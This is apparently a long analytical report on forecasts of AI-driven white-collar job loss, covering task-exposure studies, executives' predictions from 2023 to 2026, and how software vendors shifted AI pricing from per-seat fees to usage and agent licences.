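The main score counts an E1 task fully and an E2 task as half. For example, an occupation might have ten equally important tasks, with two rated E1, four E2 and four E0. Its score is 20% if only E1 tasks count, 40% if E2 tasks count as half and 60% if they count in full. Whether the occupation crosses the 50% line therefore depends on the weight given to E2 tasks.

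The weight given to extra software changes the headline results just as much. The familiar estimate that 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected uses the half weight. Human raters put only 3% of workers above that line with a chat model alone and 49% with full credit for extra software, so most of the estimated exposure came from software that developers had yet to build. GovAI's *GPTs are GPTs* summarises the version published in *Science* in 2024, which has a similar spread, from 1.8% of jobs on the narrow measure to just over 46% on the broad one.

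The raters were the researchers, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters did not come from a wide range of occupations. On 80.8% of tasks, people and GPT-4 agreed about whether a chat model alone was enough. But each group judged it enough for only about 15% of tasks, so two raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.65 on the broad measure.

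### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

Eloundou and colleagues say that their ratings do not separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, and that they do not predict when employers will adopt the technology. The share of tasks exposed is also higher than the share of hours saved. If half of a job's tasks are exposed, all tasks take equal time and AI halves the time spent on the exposed ones, the worker saves a quarter of the working week. By the formula in the first section, output would have to grow by a third to keep the same number of people busy. An employer who read "50% exposed" as "50% fewer staff" would overestimate the reduction by a factor of two, even before considering demand.

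In March 2026, Anthropic compared the ratings with how people used its Claude models and found that 97% of observed use fell on tasks that the 2023 study had rated as feasible. Since the broad measure covers only about half of all tasks, this is good evidence that the raters identified the right kinds of work. The ratings were a much poorer guide to how much of that work AI would do. In computer and mathematical occupations, they implied that AI could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. The study also rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic's researchers had not seen Claude do it.

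*Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) notes that usage data reflect one platform's users, and that people may not use AI for a suitable task because of limited access, integration costs or low demand. A decline in exposed occupations also does not prove that AI caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the deterioration to before the technology was widely available. A later section covers the employment studies.

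### What OpenAI and Microsoft were charging for

In the months around these forecasts, the companies set the first widely known prices for generative AI.

| Product | Launch | Price | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | February 2023 | $20 a month | One subscriber |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, for developers | March 2023 | $2 per million tokens | Text processed |
| GPT-4, for developers | March 2023 | $30 per million tokens read, $60 per million written | Text processed |
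| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Price announced July 2023, on sale from November | $30 a month, on top of an Office subscription | One employee |

OpenAI sold the same technology by the person and by the token. Subscriptions brought in more money. In October 2024 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that about three-quarters of revenue came from consumers. OpenAI's revenue therefore depended on how many people used ChatGPT, and much less on how many had jobs, since someone who loses a job can keep a personal subscription.

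Token prices fell quickly. Altman put the drop between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024 at about 150-fold (quoted in Willison, 2025). But OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o at launch was $5 per million tokens read, a sixth of GPT-4's. Altman's figure is closer to the drop for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model.

Microsoft named and priced Copilot for a human user. A copilot assists a pilot, and Microsoft introduced the product in March 2023 as "your copilot for work". It drafted documents in Word and summarised email for an employee, who then decided what to keep. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's earlier programming assistant, worked the same way, and Eloundou and colleagues describe its users accepting or rejecting suggestions based on their own expertise. Each licence belonged to a named person, so a customer that cut the job stopped paying both the $30 Copilot fee and the underlying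 Office subscription.

The fee was easy to justify for a tool that helped staff. For an employee on the $4,000 a month assumed in the previous section, $30 is less than 1% of pay, so the tool covers its cost if it saves about 70 minutes a month. The fee also gave Microsoft some protection against job cuts by its customers. Large companies paid $36 a month per user for a common Office plan, and Copilot raised this to $66. A customer that bought Copilot for all its staff could cut about 45% of them before Microsoft earned less than it had without Copilot.

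Microsoft had technical as well as pricing reasons to call the product a copilot. Models in 2023 made frequent mistakes and, in Altman's description, could manage only very short tasks, so someone had to check their work. Microsoft's message both suited its revenue and described the technology fairly, so this period is a weak test of whether pricing shaped what companies said.

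## January 2025 to April 2026: warnings of mass white-collar job loss

In 2025, executives began to attach dates and numbers to the kind of forecast that Altman had made without them two years earlier. By February 2026, a Microsoft executive was predicting that AI would automate most office tasks within 18 months. The heads of Nvidia and Google publicly disputed the gloomiest forecasts.

### Four forecasts in 2025

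Zuckerberg's January 2025 forecast to Rogan about AI engineers covered both Meta and "the other companies" developing them. He expected them to be very expensive to run at first. Later, he expected them to write much of the code in Meta's apps in place of people, but he gave no date for this. *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025) reported the forecast alongside Meta's plan to invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, up from $38 billion to $40 billion the year before.

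In April, Zuckerberg said that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving the goalposts. His earlier claim was about what AI could do, while this one was about how much of Meta's code it would write. But the new claim did push back the date for checking him, from the end of 2025 to between April and October 2026.

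Amodei's warning in May was much broader, covering technology, finance, law, consulting and other office work, but he said only that these losses "could" happen. Axios described how employers might first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace staff with AI agents. In Anthropic's own data at the time, people mainly used AI to help with their work. Amodei expected that to shift to full automation within "as little as a couple of years".

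The two parts of the forecast are consistent only at the low end of its unemployment range. The US labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was a little over 4% when he spoke. Raising it to 10% would add about 10 million unemployed people, and raising it to 20% would add about 27 million. If all of them had lost entry-level office jobs, and AI had eliminated half of those jobs, there would have to have been 20 million such jobs before the cuts in the first case and 54 million in the second. The second figure is nearly a third of the labour force, so 20% unemployment would require losses far beyond entry-level office work.

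Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made a narrower forecast in a June 2025 memo to staff, which Amazon also published on its website. He expected Amazon to need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He wrote that the long-run balance was "hard to know", but he expected AI to reduce Amazon's total corporate workforce "in the next few years". The forecast left out warehouse jobs, and it gave no number, whereas Krishna's 2023 estimate for IBM's back office did. Jassy also had more control over the outcome than Amodei did, because he could decide how many people Amazon hired. Fortune (2025) reported him saying soon afterwards that AI agents were already handling coding, analytics and research at Amazon.

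The memo was also good advertising for Amazon. Jassy listed the AI chips and model services that Amazon Web Services sells, and predicted billions of AI agents across every company. He told staff to work out how to do more with "scrappier teams".

In July 2025, Altman told bankers and regulators that some areas of work were "totally, totally gone", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He gave the example of customer support, claiming that AI could already do everything a company's human agents could, without making mistakes. That was an exaggeration. Eight months later, Intercom's AI customer support agent, Fin, still left about a third of conversations unresolved.

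The rest of his forecast was milder. He said that "no one knows what happens next" and that whole classes of jobs would disappear while others appeared. He thought ChatGPT diagnosed patients better than most doctors, but he still wanted a human doctor himself. He expected people to keep doing most physical work until robots arrived in three to seven years. He also thought the economy was badly short of labour, and gave the example of patients who wait an hour to see a doctor.

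Altman said each programmer might write ten times as much software and earn three times as much, while the world might want a hundred or even a thousand times more software. If pay is the only cost, the price of software would fall to 30% of its old level. Sales would have to grow tenfold to keep the same number of programmers employed, which requires a demand elasticity of about 1.9. If demand grew a hundredfold, employers would need ten times as many programmers.

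### The token tax

Along with his warning, Amodei proposed a tax on AI companies. Perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Anthropic would have to pay the tax, which Amodei told Axios was "not in my economic interest".

Axios estimated that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. In an essay the following January, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application developers together earning about $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on all of it would raise $90 billion a year, so raising the first trillion would take about 11 years. That $90 billion comes to about $9,000 a year for each of the 10 million extra unemployed people in his milder case, or about $3,300 for each of the 27 million in his more severe one.

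The tax would raise little because AI costs much less than the people it replaces. In the support department described earlier, the employer saves $3.2 million a month in wages and spends $60,000 on tokens. The tax would collect $1,800 a month, or $2.25 for each of the 800 people who lost their jobs. Altman's 2021 proposal would raise far more because it taxed the value of companies. In his essay, Amodei put the combined value of these companies at about $30 trillion, so a 2.5% tax would raise about $750 billion a year.

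By January 2026, Amodei wanted progressive taxation but was no longer committed to a particular design. The tax could be general or aimed at AI companies. He warned other billionaires that if they opposed a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

### Huang's and Pichai's replies

At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang criticized Amodei's forecast and accused him of making AI sound so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed this, pointed to his support for a transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic, and said Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

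Huang argued that AI would change every job, make some obsolete and create many others, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people". In July 2025, he said that mass job losses would come only if "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*). He also said that AI was helping people who know less about technology catch up with those who know more. In May 2026, he called the prediction of 50% losses "ridiculous" and estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs (Fortune, 2026).

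Huang's claim about productive companies is weaker than it sounds, because a company can grow by taking customers from less productive rivals, who then cut jobs. His claim about ideas is harder to dismiss, because Bessen's figures show that demand for a particular product runs out, while Huang was talking about new products. His figure of half a million jobs includes only jobs created and doesn't subtract jobs lost.

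Huang has a commercial reason to want many companies to build AI, because each could buy Nvidia's chips. At the same event, Nvidia announced a partnership with the French lab Mistral and said it had more than 20 large AI data centres in development across Europe.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, was more conciliatory. Asked about Amodei's forecast at a Bloomberg conference in June 2025, he said people should take the concerns "super seriously" and that AI could displace jobs, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He said society would need to think about retraining and new safety nets, but he refused to put a number on the losses because people had made similar predictions about automation for 20 years and it "hasn't quite played out that way".

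AI was by then writing more than a quarter of Google's new code under engineers' supervision, but Pichai expected to employ more engineers because each could do more and Google would build more products. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CEO Expects to Keep Hiring Engineers as AI Advances* (2025) reported that the growth would last at least into 2026. Pichai limited his prediction to "the near term" and to engineers, who make up only part of Google's 180,000 or so employees.

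Pichai based his long-term view on history, citing an estimate that about 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. He also pointed to India's 15,000 YouTube channels with more than a million subscribers as something nobody would have predicted 15 years earlier. Those new jobs took about eight decades to appear, while Amodei was forecasting losses within five years, so both men could be right. Burleigh (2025) reported in *As AI wipes jobs, Google CEO Sundar Pichai says it's up to* that by December 2025 Pichai was saying that "we will have to work through societal disruption" and that no job was safe, including his own.

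### The split at Davos

Executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 agreed that change was coming fast, but on little else. Shontell (2026) describes more than a dozen meetings there in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*. Amodei said software engineers would be obsolete in six to 12 months. An unnamed executive at a large technology company called AI a human "substitute" that would take over nearly every job in turn, starting with engineers and call centres. An Asian technology chief expected a steep fall in jobs over a few years, followed by a steep rise.

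The optimists included David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who thought people were far more worried than current job figures justified and feared that American pessimism would help China win the AI race. Taso Du Val, who runs the freelancer network Toptal, was seeing demand for workers rise in many areas. Bill McDermott of ServiceNow, a software vendor with 30,000 employees, had promised not to lay people off even though AI agents were already doing some of their work. Staff from its IT department had become managers of the agents or retrained for other roles.

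Axios wrote in May 2025 that other leading AI executives privately shared Amodei's concern, and comments from the unnamed executive at Davos support this. But the head of an AI start-up, who also spoke anonymously to Shontell, expected AI to create more jobs than it replaced. Executives seem to have disagreed in private as much as they did in public.

### Amodei's argument in "The Adolescence of Technology"

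A week later, Amodei published his reasoning at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which begins with how people normally adapt to machines, using farming as the example. At first, machines speed up parts of the job and wages rise. Then they take over most of it, but farmers can still prosper, because even when machines do 90% of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Eventually machines do nearly everything and farm jobs disappear, but the workers move to factories and later to offices. The argument Amodei made alongside Dimon in May 2026 described the middle stage, which he had presented in January as temporary.

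Amodei wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path, partly because it was advancing so quickly. In two years, AI had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He accepted that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not stop the labour market from recovering.

His more important reason is that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans". Finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities at entry level, so when one of them shrank in the past, graduates could move to another. He argues that AI threatens all three at once and would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, Amodei predicts few new tasks in which people have the advantage. The rest of his argument depends on this prediction about future models. He agreed that AI was probably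 not displacing jobs yet.

People have also kept jobs in the past because machines left some of the work to them. If a machine makes widgets but someone must load the raw material, and loading takes 1% of the old effort, workers can stay busy by making a hundred times as many widgets. AI labs look for such gaps and train the next model to fill them. As the last gaps close, the growth in output needed to keep everyone busy rises steeply, which makes it much harder for demand to keep up.

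### Why AI might climb from lower to higher skill levels

Amodei also thinks that AI advances from the bottom of the ability range to the top. Anthropic's models went from "a mediocre coder" to "a strong coder" to "a very strong coder", and he saw the same progression beginning in other office work. Workers can learn a new skill if a technology replaces their old one, but they don't have that option if AI surpasses their general ability, which is much harder to change. Amodei feared that these people could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

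The evidence for this comes mostly from programming, where progress is easiest to measure. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, later called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong in some tasks and weak in others of similar difficulty. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the disagreement in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. If AI is uneven in this way, a person of modest ability may still do part of a job better than AI can.

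The essay also does not clearly distinguish low ability from lack of experience. First-year lawyers do entry-level work because they are new, and they normally outgrow it. If AI takes over that work, able people never get the training that would put them ahead of the models. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn had described this in May 2025 as AI breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". Paying firms to train juniors might help with this problem, but it would do little for people whose abilities AI had permanently surpassed.

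### Amodei's answers to sceptics

Some economists expect businesses to adopt AI slowly. Amodei agreed that adoption takes time, which he said was why he predicted job losses over one to five years even though he expected AI capable of most jobs to arrive sooner. But he thought slow adoption would only delay the losses, because start-ups would help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers. He thought moving people into physical work would also bring only a short delay, since better AI would speed up the development of robots. He was less sure about work that needs a human touch, but his sister had found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy, and he doubted there was enough such work to employ nearly everyone.

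The most technical objection is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, even if someone else is better at everything. It implies that people will always have some work, but not that the work will pay well. In the support department, the tokens for one query cost 25 cents, and a person answers 300 queries a month, so a person matching the AI's price would earn $75 a month. Amodei argued that wages could end up very low, or that tiny transaction costs could make hiring a person not worth the trouble. His argument is weaker if computing power is scarce, because suppliers would then save AI for its most valuable uses and its price elsewhere would rise.

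In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought Amodei was sincere but noted that the essay also worked as marketing, since Anthropic's reputation for caution appeals to corporate buyers. Kahn also checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. Amodei was right about the technology but overestimated how quickly other businesses would adopt it, and his jobs forecast depends on both.

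Amodei also wrote that AI companies have some influence over whether customers use their products to do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people. He hoped to steer customers towards doing more work, but admitted that any competitive AI company would have to serve both kinds of customer.

### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

In an interview with the Financial Times published on 12 February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks".

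Suleyman forecast the automation of tasks and gave no figure for jobs. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, extended his forecast to "all white-collar work". Still, automating most of a lawyer's tasks is a much stronger claim than Altman made in 2023, when he described AI as handling tasks that take a minute. Angelo noted that lawyers and accountants were still using AI for limited tasks such as reviewing documents, with only small gains in productivity.

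The forecast doesn't fit well with the theory that pricing shapes what executives say. Microsoft earned most of its Office revenue by charging per user, so it had reason to reassure customers that their staff would remain. Suleyman may have made the forecast partly because he had another product to sell. TechSpot reports that he described a "professional-grade AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that Microsoft expected would win it a large share of the corporate market. He had also called AI labour-replacing before he joined Microsoft.

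The table shows when each forecast can be checked.

| Date | Who | Forecast | Kind of claim | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | Tasks | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI writes most of Meta's code | One firm | April to October 2026 |
| May 2025 | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | Many occupations, whole economy | May 2026 to May 2030 |
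| June 2025 | Jassy | Fewer corporate staff at Amazon | One firm | "Next few years" |
| July 2025 | Altman | AI takes over customer support | One occupation | No date |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Software engineers obsolete | One occupation | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | Most professional tasks at a computer automated | Tasks | February to August 2027 |

Amodei was the only one of the five to give a figure for job losses across the economy. Outside the AI industry, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would halve white-collar jobs in the United States.

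### Selling AI against the wage bill

While executives argued about jobs, vendors were marketing AI agents to companies as a kind of worker. Salesforce called its agents "digital labor". The term encourages customers to compare the price with a salary and to pay from the wage budget, which is much larger than the software budget. In the support department, wages are 40 times the seat fees.

Altman made the same comparison when he spoke to the bankers in July 2025. He said that knowledge work that would have cost $10,000 the previous year now cost $1 or even ten cents. His example was a program to control the lights and music in his house, which AI had written in five minutes for less than a dollar. He said he would once have paid a top programmer for 20 to 40 hours of work to write it. Axios reported that it had talked to scores of chief executives, and that all of them were trying to work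 out when AI could displace workers at scale.

Altman's figures show a weakness in the pitch. A vendor that does $10,000 of work for $1 earns $1, and the customer keeps the rest. The wage bill is a good measure of the vendor's market only if the vendor can charge a substantial share of the wage, but competition between AI labs pushes prices down. Altman expected the cost of AI to keep falling more than tenfold a year.

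At $0.99 per resolved query, the vendor in the support example collects about 7% of the wages it replaces. At that rate, Amodei's $3 trillion of revenue would correspond to about $40 trillion of replaced wages, out of very roughly $60 trillion paid worldwide each year. AI companies could also reach $3 trillion by charging more or by doing work that nobody is paid to do today, and the latter is compatible with full employment.

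### Did the investment need these forecasts?

David Stout, who runs the AI company webAI, argued in *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) that the industry had to predict mass job losses because smaller claims would not justify its spending. He wrote that a promise to help people work 20% faster would not satisfy investors who had put in billions, but a claim to wipe out half of entry-level jobs might. He pointed out that the companies making these forecasts were still hiring thousands of engineers. Stout also has an interest, since he recommends putting AI in the hands of individual organisations instead of "distant systems".

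Rough arithmetic partly supports his argument. Helping an employee on $4,000 a month work 20% faster is worth about $800 a month. If vendors could charge a tenth of that for each of 100 million office workers, they would earn $96 billion a year. Meta and Google alone planned to invest at least $135 billion in 2025, although much of that was for advertising, search and video. Zuckerberg's remarks also fit the argument. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the AI engineer "potentially one of the most important innovations in history". It also quoted an analyst who thought a new model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek could make Meta's AI spending look "bloated, not visionary".

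But the argument doesn't fit who made the forecasts. Pichai was investing $75 billion in 2025, up from about $20 billion a few years earlier, while promising to hire more engineers. Huang, whose company gained most directly from the spending on chips, was the loudest critic of the job forecasts. When OpenAI was a month-old non-profit with no investors to satisfy, Altman had already predicted that technology would eliminate jobs.

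Stout's claim that the immediate pressure was falling on software vendors that charge by the seat was better supported. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched AI agents that could do much of what business software does, and investors sold software shares heavily. The selloff came about a week before Suleyman's interview.

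## Late 2024 to mid-2026: vendors change what they charge for

Software vendors were changing their prices well before investors sold software companies' shares in February 2026. Once vendors added AI to their products, heavy use and customers' job cuts both threatened the flat fee per person.

The cost of heavy use was clearest in programming. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, sold its Copilot assistant to businesses at $19 per user per month. When it announced new pricing, GitHub (2026) said that customers could pay the same for a quick question as for a coding session in which the AI worked alone for hours, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the difference in cost. At the $5 per million tokens assumed in the support example, $19 buys 3.8 million tokens. An agent that rereads a large body of code at every step can use that many in one long session.

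Vendors offered to automate tasks done by office workers who, as The Information pointed out, were also the people using their subscriptions, so any resulting job cuts threatened the vendors' own subscription revenue.

### Salesforce tries three prices

Salesforce launched Agentforce, its AI agents for customer service and other business work, in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether the question was easy or hard. According to *Salesforce Shifts to Agentforce Flex Credits* (2025), months of complaints and overspent budgets followed. In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) added the option to pay in credits, at ten cents for each action an agent takes, such as updating a customer's record. Salesforce defended the change by comparing a lawyer who charges $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn for $30.

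A conversation paid for in credits costs the old price of $2 only if the agent takes 20 actions, so the new price was a large cut for simple work. In the support example, the vendor earns 30 cents if the agent resolves a query in three actions and 40 cents if the agent needs four, compared with the 33 cents the vendor loses in seat fees.

By December 2025 Salesforce was moving back towards charging per user. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said this was because customers wanted predictable bills. *Salesforce CEO Starts the AI Pricing Conversation Enterprises Can't Ignore* (Devlin, 2025) described finance and technology chiefs demanding that predictability before they would use AI agents beyond pilot projects. Benioff also thought Salesforce could justify charging three or four times as much for tools up to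 ten times as valuable, and he wasn't worried that customers with fewer employees would buy fewer subscriptions.

His confidence depends on the price rise. If Salesforce charged four times as much per seat, a customer could cut three-quarters of its users and still pay Salesforce the same amount. The support department in the example cuts 80%, so its seat fees would still fall from $100,000 a month to $80,000.

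Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes an agreement Salesforce also offered large customers, which gives them unlimited use of Agentforce and Salesforce's data products for a fixed fee over two or three years. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief revenue officer, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals. A customer that cuts staff halfway through the agreement still pays the full fee until renewal. But Salesforce again bears the cost of heavy use, the same risk GitHub was trying to shed.

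### Licences for AI agents

Microsoft first told investors that there was no problem. At a conference held by the bank UBS in December 2025, an analyst told Rajesh Jha, who ran Office, Windows and Microsoft's business applications, that investors in every subscription software company were worried about job cuts. Jha replied that he was "not seeing AI as driving down seats" in Microsoft 365, the Office subscription, according to Microsoft's transcript, *UBS Global Technology Conference* (2025). Microsoft 365 had more than 400 million paid users, and the number of seats had grown 6% in a year.

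That growth is weak evidence about office jobs. Jha said it came from small and medium-sized businesses and from frontline workers, such as shop staff and nurses, while the market among large companies was mature. Large employers could be cutting office staff even as the total grows.

He then suggested that AI could increase the number of seats. He expected organisations to have more agents than people, and thought many agents would need an identity, a mailbox, a place in the address book and a computer to work on. "All of those embodied agents are seat opportunities," he said.

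Press accounts later illustrated the idea with figures that Jha did not give at the conference. *Microsoft top manager believes AI agents need to buy software licenses*, a dev.ua article citing Business Insider, describes a company with 20 employees and 20 licences that cuts its staff to ten and gives each of them five agents. The company could still end up paying for 50 seats. That total covers only the agents, and if the ten employees also need licences, it rises to 60. TechSpot describes the 50 as additional licences, which is consistent with a total of 60.

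The vendor would sell three times as many licences at full price to a company with half the staff. Even at a fifth of the human price, the 50 agents would bring in as much revenue as the ten people who left.

Agent seats are a weak basis for pricing because the customer decides how many agents there are. Seat pricing works for people because an employee can only do one person's work, so a larger workload needs more employees. One software agent can handle thousands of conversations at once. If the company in the example merged its 50 agents into one, it would need 11 licences, nine fewer than it had before the job cuts. A vendor could prevent this by capping the work each agent may do, but it would then in effect be charging for usage.

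Jha described the agents that would need seats as the least mature type. Most agents he talked about were closer to ordinary software, such as a departmental template for legal documents or an automated help desk for staff questions. He expected the "digital workers" that join meetings and appear on the organisation chart to start arriving during 2026. In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was still arguing that companies should give agents identities and treat them more like employees (Okemwa, 2026, *You need to give them identities*).

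Nenad Milicevic, a partner at the consultancy AlixPartners, thinks customers will refuse to pay for AI agents' licences. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft floats pricing AI agents as paid software users* (2026) sets out the objection that agents reduce the number of people who use a piece of software, so customers need fewer licences and have good reason to challenge the price. If an agent only does what its owner tells it to, a second licence for the agent charges the customer twice for one user. Vendors that insist on charging for agents' access may lose customers to rivals that let agents in freely.

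Having fewer human users also makes it easier for a customer to switch vendors. A company with 1,000 support staff trained on one product must retrain all of them to switch, while a company with 200 staff and some agents has far fewer people to retrain. Charles Lamanna, another Microsoft executive, made a similar point in September 2026. He predicted that most business software would end up running behind AI agents instead of in front of people, and that many applications would lose pricing power and customer loyalty as a result (Bishop, 2026, *'Agents are very harsh customers'*). Lamanna's forecast is hard to reconcile with Jha's, though Microsoft could benefit from both if customers run their agents through Copilot and treat other vendors' software as interchangeable.

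Microsoft answers the charge of double billing by saying that an agent with its own mailbox and access to company data uses real services. Someone has to control what the agent can see and keep a record of what it does. Microsoft sells Agent 365 for this purpose, and by October 2026 customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it. But Foley (2026), in *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways*, noted that Microsoft licensed Agent 365 per user and would probably add usage fees. Agent 365 was the natural product on which to introduce a fee for each agent, so the per-user license suggests that Microsoft was not confident customers would accept one.

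### The fall in software shares

Investors lost confidence in software companies between Jha's remarks and Microsoft's next pricing change. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, reported that investors treated the plug-ins as a possible replacement for widely used business products.

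The following Tuesday the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost almost 16% in a day, and the data companies RELX and London Stock Exchange Group lost 14% and nearly 13%. By Wednesday's close the index had fallen six sessions in a row, losing almost 13%. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put the loss at about $830 billion, despite its headline.

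The plug-ins cannot explain all of the losses, which began on 28 January, two days before the plug-ins came out. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reported that a large fund of software shares lost 15% over January, its worst month since 2008. Claude Cowork itself had come out earlier in January.

An analyst at Piper Sandler, quoted by Axios, named two investor fears. One was "seat-compression", meaning customers buy fewer licences because they have fewer staff, and the other was "vibe coding", in which customers get AI to write their own software. Only the first is about jobs. The companies whose shares fell furthest on the Tuesday sell legal and financial information, and their shareholders had more reason to worry about a rival product than about a fall in the number of lawyers. James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management did connect the selloff to jobs, telling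 Reuters his biggest fear was that it was an early warning for the labour market.

The index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its level in late January. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to the fear that companies would build software in-house. Microsoft's shares also fell, and by 9 March they were down more than 14% since the launch of Claude Cowork. Fortune (2026) described that day's new Copilot products as partly an attempt to reassure investors.

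On 3 February, while the shares were falling, Huang called the fear that AI would replace software "illogical". The index kept falling until April, and its recovery began only in late June. By 6 October it had recovered from its 26% fall and stood 5% higher than at the start of the year. Analysts' forecasts of the sector's earnings growth for 2026 had risen from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought the harder test would come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

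The recovery doesn't settle the question about seats, because vendors can earn more from customers with fewer employees by charging more per employee or billing for the AI as well. Microsoft was doing both by October.

### Microsoft adds a meter

Microsoft's revenue per seat had been rising for some time. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 grew 15% after adjusting for currency effects, while the number of seats grew 6%, so revenue per seat rose by about 8%. The causes included Copilot and a more expensive edition with extra security features. At that rate, customers could cut about 8% of their seats each year without reducing Microsoft's revenue from these subscriptions.

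Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot rose quickly during 2026:

| Reported in | Paid Copilot seats |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million |
| April 2026 | More than 20 million |
| July 2026 | More than 30 million |

Accenture alone had over 740,000 seats by April, and NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff by July. But 30 million is only about 7% of Microsoft 365's paid users, so the Copilot fee helps protect Microsoft from job cuts in only a small part of its customer base. Foley reported that many customers got 20% to 40% off the $30 monthly fee. If every customer did, 30 million seats would earn $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of Microsoft's revenue.

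On 29 April 2026, Nadella told investors that "any per-user business of ours, whether it's productivity, coding, security" would become a per-user and usage business (Microsoft, 2026). Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley had asked who would pay for AI when companies' technology budgets weren't growing. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, described a worker plus an agent, with a licence for the worker and usage-based charges for the agent. Nadella said the money would come from agents lowering some cost or raising some revenue for the customer, but he did not say whether that cost would be wages.

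Six months later, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella was more specific, explaining that IT departments usually pay for subscriptions, while usage charges give access to other departments' budgets. This is a more cautious version of Salesforce's "digital labor" pitch.

Pricing changed first in customer service. Nearly 60% of Microsoft's customers for service software were already buying usage credits in April. Hood also reported weaker renewals in Dynamics 365, the business applications that include this software, as customers divided their spending between seats and the newer mix of seats and usage. This is the closest Microsoft's accounts come to showing the loss of seat revenue that investors feared, and it appeared in the same line of work where Intercom had stopped charging by seat for its AI agent. The accounts don't separate customers with fewer staff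 from those who only moved money from one kind of fee to the other.

GitHub Copilot changed its pricing the most. Until the end of May 2026, each licence came with an allowance of "premium requests", and a long request used up no more of it than a short one. From 1 June, GitHub charged for tokens instead. The business licence still cost $19 a month but now included $19 of credit, which companies could pool across their staff. Companies paid published token prices for any use beyond the pool, unless they set a cap. To ease the change, GitHub raised the credit to $30 for the first three months.

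The new scheme removes much of the link between GitHub's revenue and its customers' headcount. Suppose a company has 100 programmers who each use $40 of tokens a month. Under a flat fee, halving the team cuts its monthly bill from $1,900 to $950. Under the new scheme, it pays $4,000, of which $1,900 is for licences and $2,100 for extra tokens. If it halves the team and the remaining 50 use as many tokens as the 100 did to do the same work, it still pays $4,000, with $950 for licences and $3,050 for extra tokens. GitHub's revenue depends on headcount only when a customer uses less than its pooled credit.

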